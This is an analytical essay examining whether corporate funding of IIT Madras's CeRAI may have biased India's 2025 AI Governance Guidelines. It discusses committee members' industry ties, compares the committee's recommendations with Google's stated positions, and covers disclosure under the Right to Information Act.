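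MeitY appointed Ravindran in his capacity as a professor at IIT Madras, so CeRAI had no formal say in the Guidelines. But he can still have a conflict of interest, because he remains responsible for keeping CeRAI funded while he chairs a government committee.

### Could the funding bias the advice?

Google, Ericsson and Roche fund CeRAI, and two of them have employees on its governing council. All three gain or lose from the rules on AI, which CeRAI's people help to write. Most people are more receptive to those who support their work, so CeRAI's advice could favour its funders without anyone intending it.

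The funders have an interest in the rules. Google develops large AI models and runs some of the world's biggest online platforms, so Indian rules on training data and harmful content affect it directly. The relevant rules for Ericsson are technical. India's telecoms standards body is writing a standard for rating the robustness of AI in networks, and an official from the telecoms department sat on Ravindran's committee. Roche sells into healthcare, which the committee named as a sector where risky uses of AI may need extra safeguards.

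CeRAI has not published a budget, so its dependence on the three companies is harder to judge. Its professors would probably keep their salaries if every member left, though some of its other staff might not. Ravindran's ties to industry also predate the centre and extend beyond it. HCSS reports that he has held a visiting position at Google Research and has worked closely with the research labs of a dozen companies, including Google, Ericsson, Intel, IBM and Adobe. He would still have known Google's researchers well if the company had never funded CeRAI. But these companies want different things from AI policy, and somebody who works with all of them has less reason to favour one.

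At least two of CeRAI's people do help to write the rules. The second is Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer and member of the July committee who has been an associate research fellow at CeRAI. According to IIT Madras' *Amlan Mohanty* page, he previously managed Google's public policy work in India on AI, privacy and online platforms. CIO Insider reported that he worked at Google from 2018 to 2022 and has since joined the AI company Anthropic. His career gave the committee a link to Google that did not depend on the company's grant. There is nothing improper in such a career, and India probably has few lawyers with as much experience of AI policy.

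The committee also had influences other than company money. Five of its eleven members were officials from MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission or the telecoms department. Another member, Kalika Bali, worked at Microsoft Research India, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Microsoft is not known to fund CeRAI. An AI company had several ways to be heard without joining the consortium.

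### What the committee recommended

If the funding biased the committee, its recommendations should be closer to what the funders want than they would otherwise have been. Three recommendations are worth comparing with what Google wants.

The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. It recommended that existing regulators apply existing laws in their own sectors, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute, and that companies adopt voluntary measures for the rest. Google took a similar position in comments to the US government in 2023, favouring regulation by existing sector agencies with a central technical body to advise them.

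However, the government already favoured this approach in April 2023, the month CeRAI opened, when it told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI", as quoted by Carnegie Endowment (2024). MeitY instructed the committee to recommend a framework that "promotes innovation and adoption". When the Guidelines came out, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". Sinha (2025), who quotes Krishnan in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, criticised the Guidelines for relying on self-regulation and including little on liability. Sinha attributed this to the government's hands-off approach and did not mention CeRAI or its funders.

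MeitY's own committee was unlikely to ask for an AI law in 2025, whoever chaired it. But the government had not been entirely consistent. At about the time of the statement to Parliament, MeitY also published plans for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems, and a committee that wanted stricter rules could have built on those plans.

Some invented numbers show why the match with Google's position is such weak evidence. Suppose that a committee with no ties to AI companies would have advised against a new law 90 percent of the time, given its instructions, and that a biased one would have done so 98 percent of the time:

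0.98 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.09

The advice should then raise the odds of committee bias by only about 9 percent. Someone who put the probability of bias at 50 percent before reading the Guidelines would raise it to about 52 percent.

**Text and data mining.** Developers train AI models on huge collections of text and images, much of it copyrighted. India's copyright law has only narrow exceptions, which may not cover this use. Ravindran's committee suggested that a separate government committee, which was already studying the question, consider allowing text and data mining while protecting copyright holders. Google defended such exceptions in its March 2025 submission on US AI policy.

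This match is more informative, because the government had not announced a preference. MeitY acknowledged that technology companies, news publishers and artists had given it "strong and divergent views". But the committee's advice fits a preference for AI developers in general at least as well as a preference for Google, because a text and data mining exception helps every developer. India was paying part of the computing costs of four start-ups building national AI models, and these start-ups need training data as much as Google does. The committee could also point to Japan, Singapore and the European Union, which already have such exceptions.

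Indian law protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, as long as they only pass it on. The committee wrote that this protection does not seem to apply to many AI systems that generate or change content. If the courts or Parliament agree, chatbot makers, including Google, could be liable for harmful answers. The committee would have had no reason to raise liability if it were simply following Google's wishes. It also called for immediate action on harmful deepfakes and wanted companies to give people a way to complain about harm from AI.

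### CeRAI's paper on self-regulation

The clearest sign of CeRAI's influence on the Guidelines is a paper by Mohanty on AI self-regulation, which the centre published in April 2025, three months before MeitY appointed the committee. According to CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*, Ravindran spoke at the launch, as did Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official who would also join the committee.

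The Guidelines cite the paper and make many of the same recommendations. Mohanty and the committee both recommended financial, regulatory, technical and reputational incentives for companies that adopt voluntary measures. Both suggested transparency reports, self-certification, audits and monitoring by other companies as ways to hold firms to their promises, and both wanted a classification of AI risks based on evidence of harm in India. Some similarity is to be expected because Mohanty sat on the committee, but it shows that work published by CeRAI can reach national policy within months.

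Mohanty argued that self-regulation is a complete approach to risk in its own right and should not be seen as "a precursor to binding rules". The committee was stricter on this point, writing that some voluntary measures could become mandatory as the industry matures and that sector regulators would then enforce them.

It is unclear whether Google's money affected the paper. CeRAI's announcement does not name a funder for it. Mohanty based his analysis partly on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts, so readers cannot tell how many worked for AI companies. Voluntary commitments were not a new idea, since the January draft had already recommended them and Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report a Medley of Approaches* had criticised it for that. But Ravindran helped produce that draft, so it is not independent evidence that the committee would have reached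 the same view without him.

Carnegie Endowment's *India's AI Regulation Journey* (2025), which presented research that Mohanty had co-written, reported broad agreement in the field that India needs no AI-specific law. The agreement may well be real, but the same few people measured it, recommended a policy based on it and then helped to draft the national guidelines.

Voluntary rules can also suit large companies more than small ones. Tech Policy Press's *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* warned that dominant firms could shape the standards to their advantage, and called for independent oversight of audits. Google has had its own AI principles since 2018 and could easily comply with a code that resembled them.

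### Two white papers from 2026

In a white paper published on 19 November 2026, CeRAI and the Wadhwani School urged India to stop relying too much on large, resource-hungry AI models and to develop smaller, specialised and multilingual systems instead. According to Deccan Chronicle, they argued that these would deliver the most public value for the least computing power, energy and money. Google, CeRAI's first funder, spends enormous sums on large models and sells access to them, so it is unlikely to have wanted this advice. The choice of subject suggests that the centre was not afraid to annoy Google.

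There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Google also offers small models, so the advice would hurt its business less than that of a company that sells only large ones. The government also already agreed with the advice. The 2025 Guidelines encouraged "lightweight" models, and the government repeated the point just before the summit, in Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). A World Bank economist gave similar advice in October 2026, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). Ravindran has also written in favour of specialised models and models for Indian languages, in *AI models for India*. The paper is good evidence that CeRAI can disagree with Google, but it doesn't show that the centre would disagree with Google and MeitY at the same time.

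A month earlier, CeRAI had published a white paper on AI and jobs that an AI company would like better. One of its three recommendations was to "continue encouraging AI diffusion", according to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026). The researchers also wanted investment to make the most advanced AI more affordable for tasks that need it. The other two recommendations were to research India's labour market and to help workers whose jobs change. The researchers warned against automating too much to save money. The two papers together do not follow any one company's position.

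It is unclear who paid for either paper. The press reports name no funder, and the full text of the November paper is hard to find.

### Research on funding and findings

The best evidence that funding can affect findings comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

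These figures do not transfer directly to CeRAI. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product, and it may design the trial and hold the data. Google gave money to a whole centre, and nobody has reported that it had any part in the Guidelines. The review also gives an average over many studies, which is weak evidence about one committee. But policy advice lacks some of the protections of drug trials. Researchers usually have to register a trial and state in advance what they will measure, while a committee can weigh the arguments however it likes. The bias in policy advice could therefore be smaller or larger than in medicine.

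CeRAI's position is common in AI research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research and worried in particular about academics who advise governments. Their figures don't measure whether the funding changed anyone's advice. With funding this common, a government that refused every adviser with industry money would probably lose many of the people who understand AI best.

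### Disclosure and the right to information

The usual remedy is to keep the experts and disclose their interests. The Guidelines give each committee member's name and position but do not appear to include a statement of interests, and the positions are incomplete. They list Ravindran as a professor at IIT Madras, without mentioning CeRAI or its funders. They list Mohanty only as a fellow of the government think tank NITI Aayog and Bali only as an adviser to IndiaAI, although the government's press release about the Guidelines included Bali's post at Microsoft.

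These connections were public. CeRAI names its member companies on its website, and Mohanty's biographies mention Google. But a publisher or artist who read the committee's advice on copyright would have had to look up each member to find them. A few lines in the annex would have been enough to disclose them. The members may have declared their interests to MeitY in private. If so, the ministry could still publish the declarations.

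Any Indian citizen can also request documents from IIT Madras, because it is a public authority under India's Right to Information Act of 2005. The standard fee is ₹10, and the university normally has 30 days to reply. A request could cover Google's grant letter, the agreements with Ericsson and Roche, the amount each company has paid, and the minutes of the governing council.

The university could withhold trade secrets or other confidential business information if disclosure would harm a company's competitive position, unless the public interest in releasing it was strong enough. The company would have a chance to object before any release. A clause about a planned Roche product might well stay private, but the university would find it much harder to argue that the size of a membership fee is a trade secret. Anyone who is refused can appeal within the university and then to the Central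 Information Commission.

The Act applies to MeitY but not to the companies, so a citizen could ask the ministry whether it required the committee's members to declare their interests, and what they declared.
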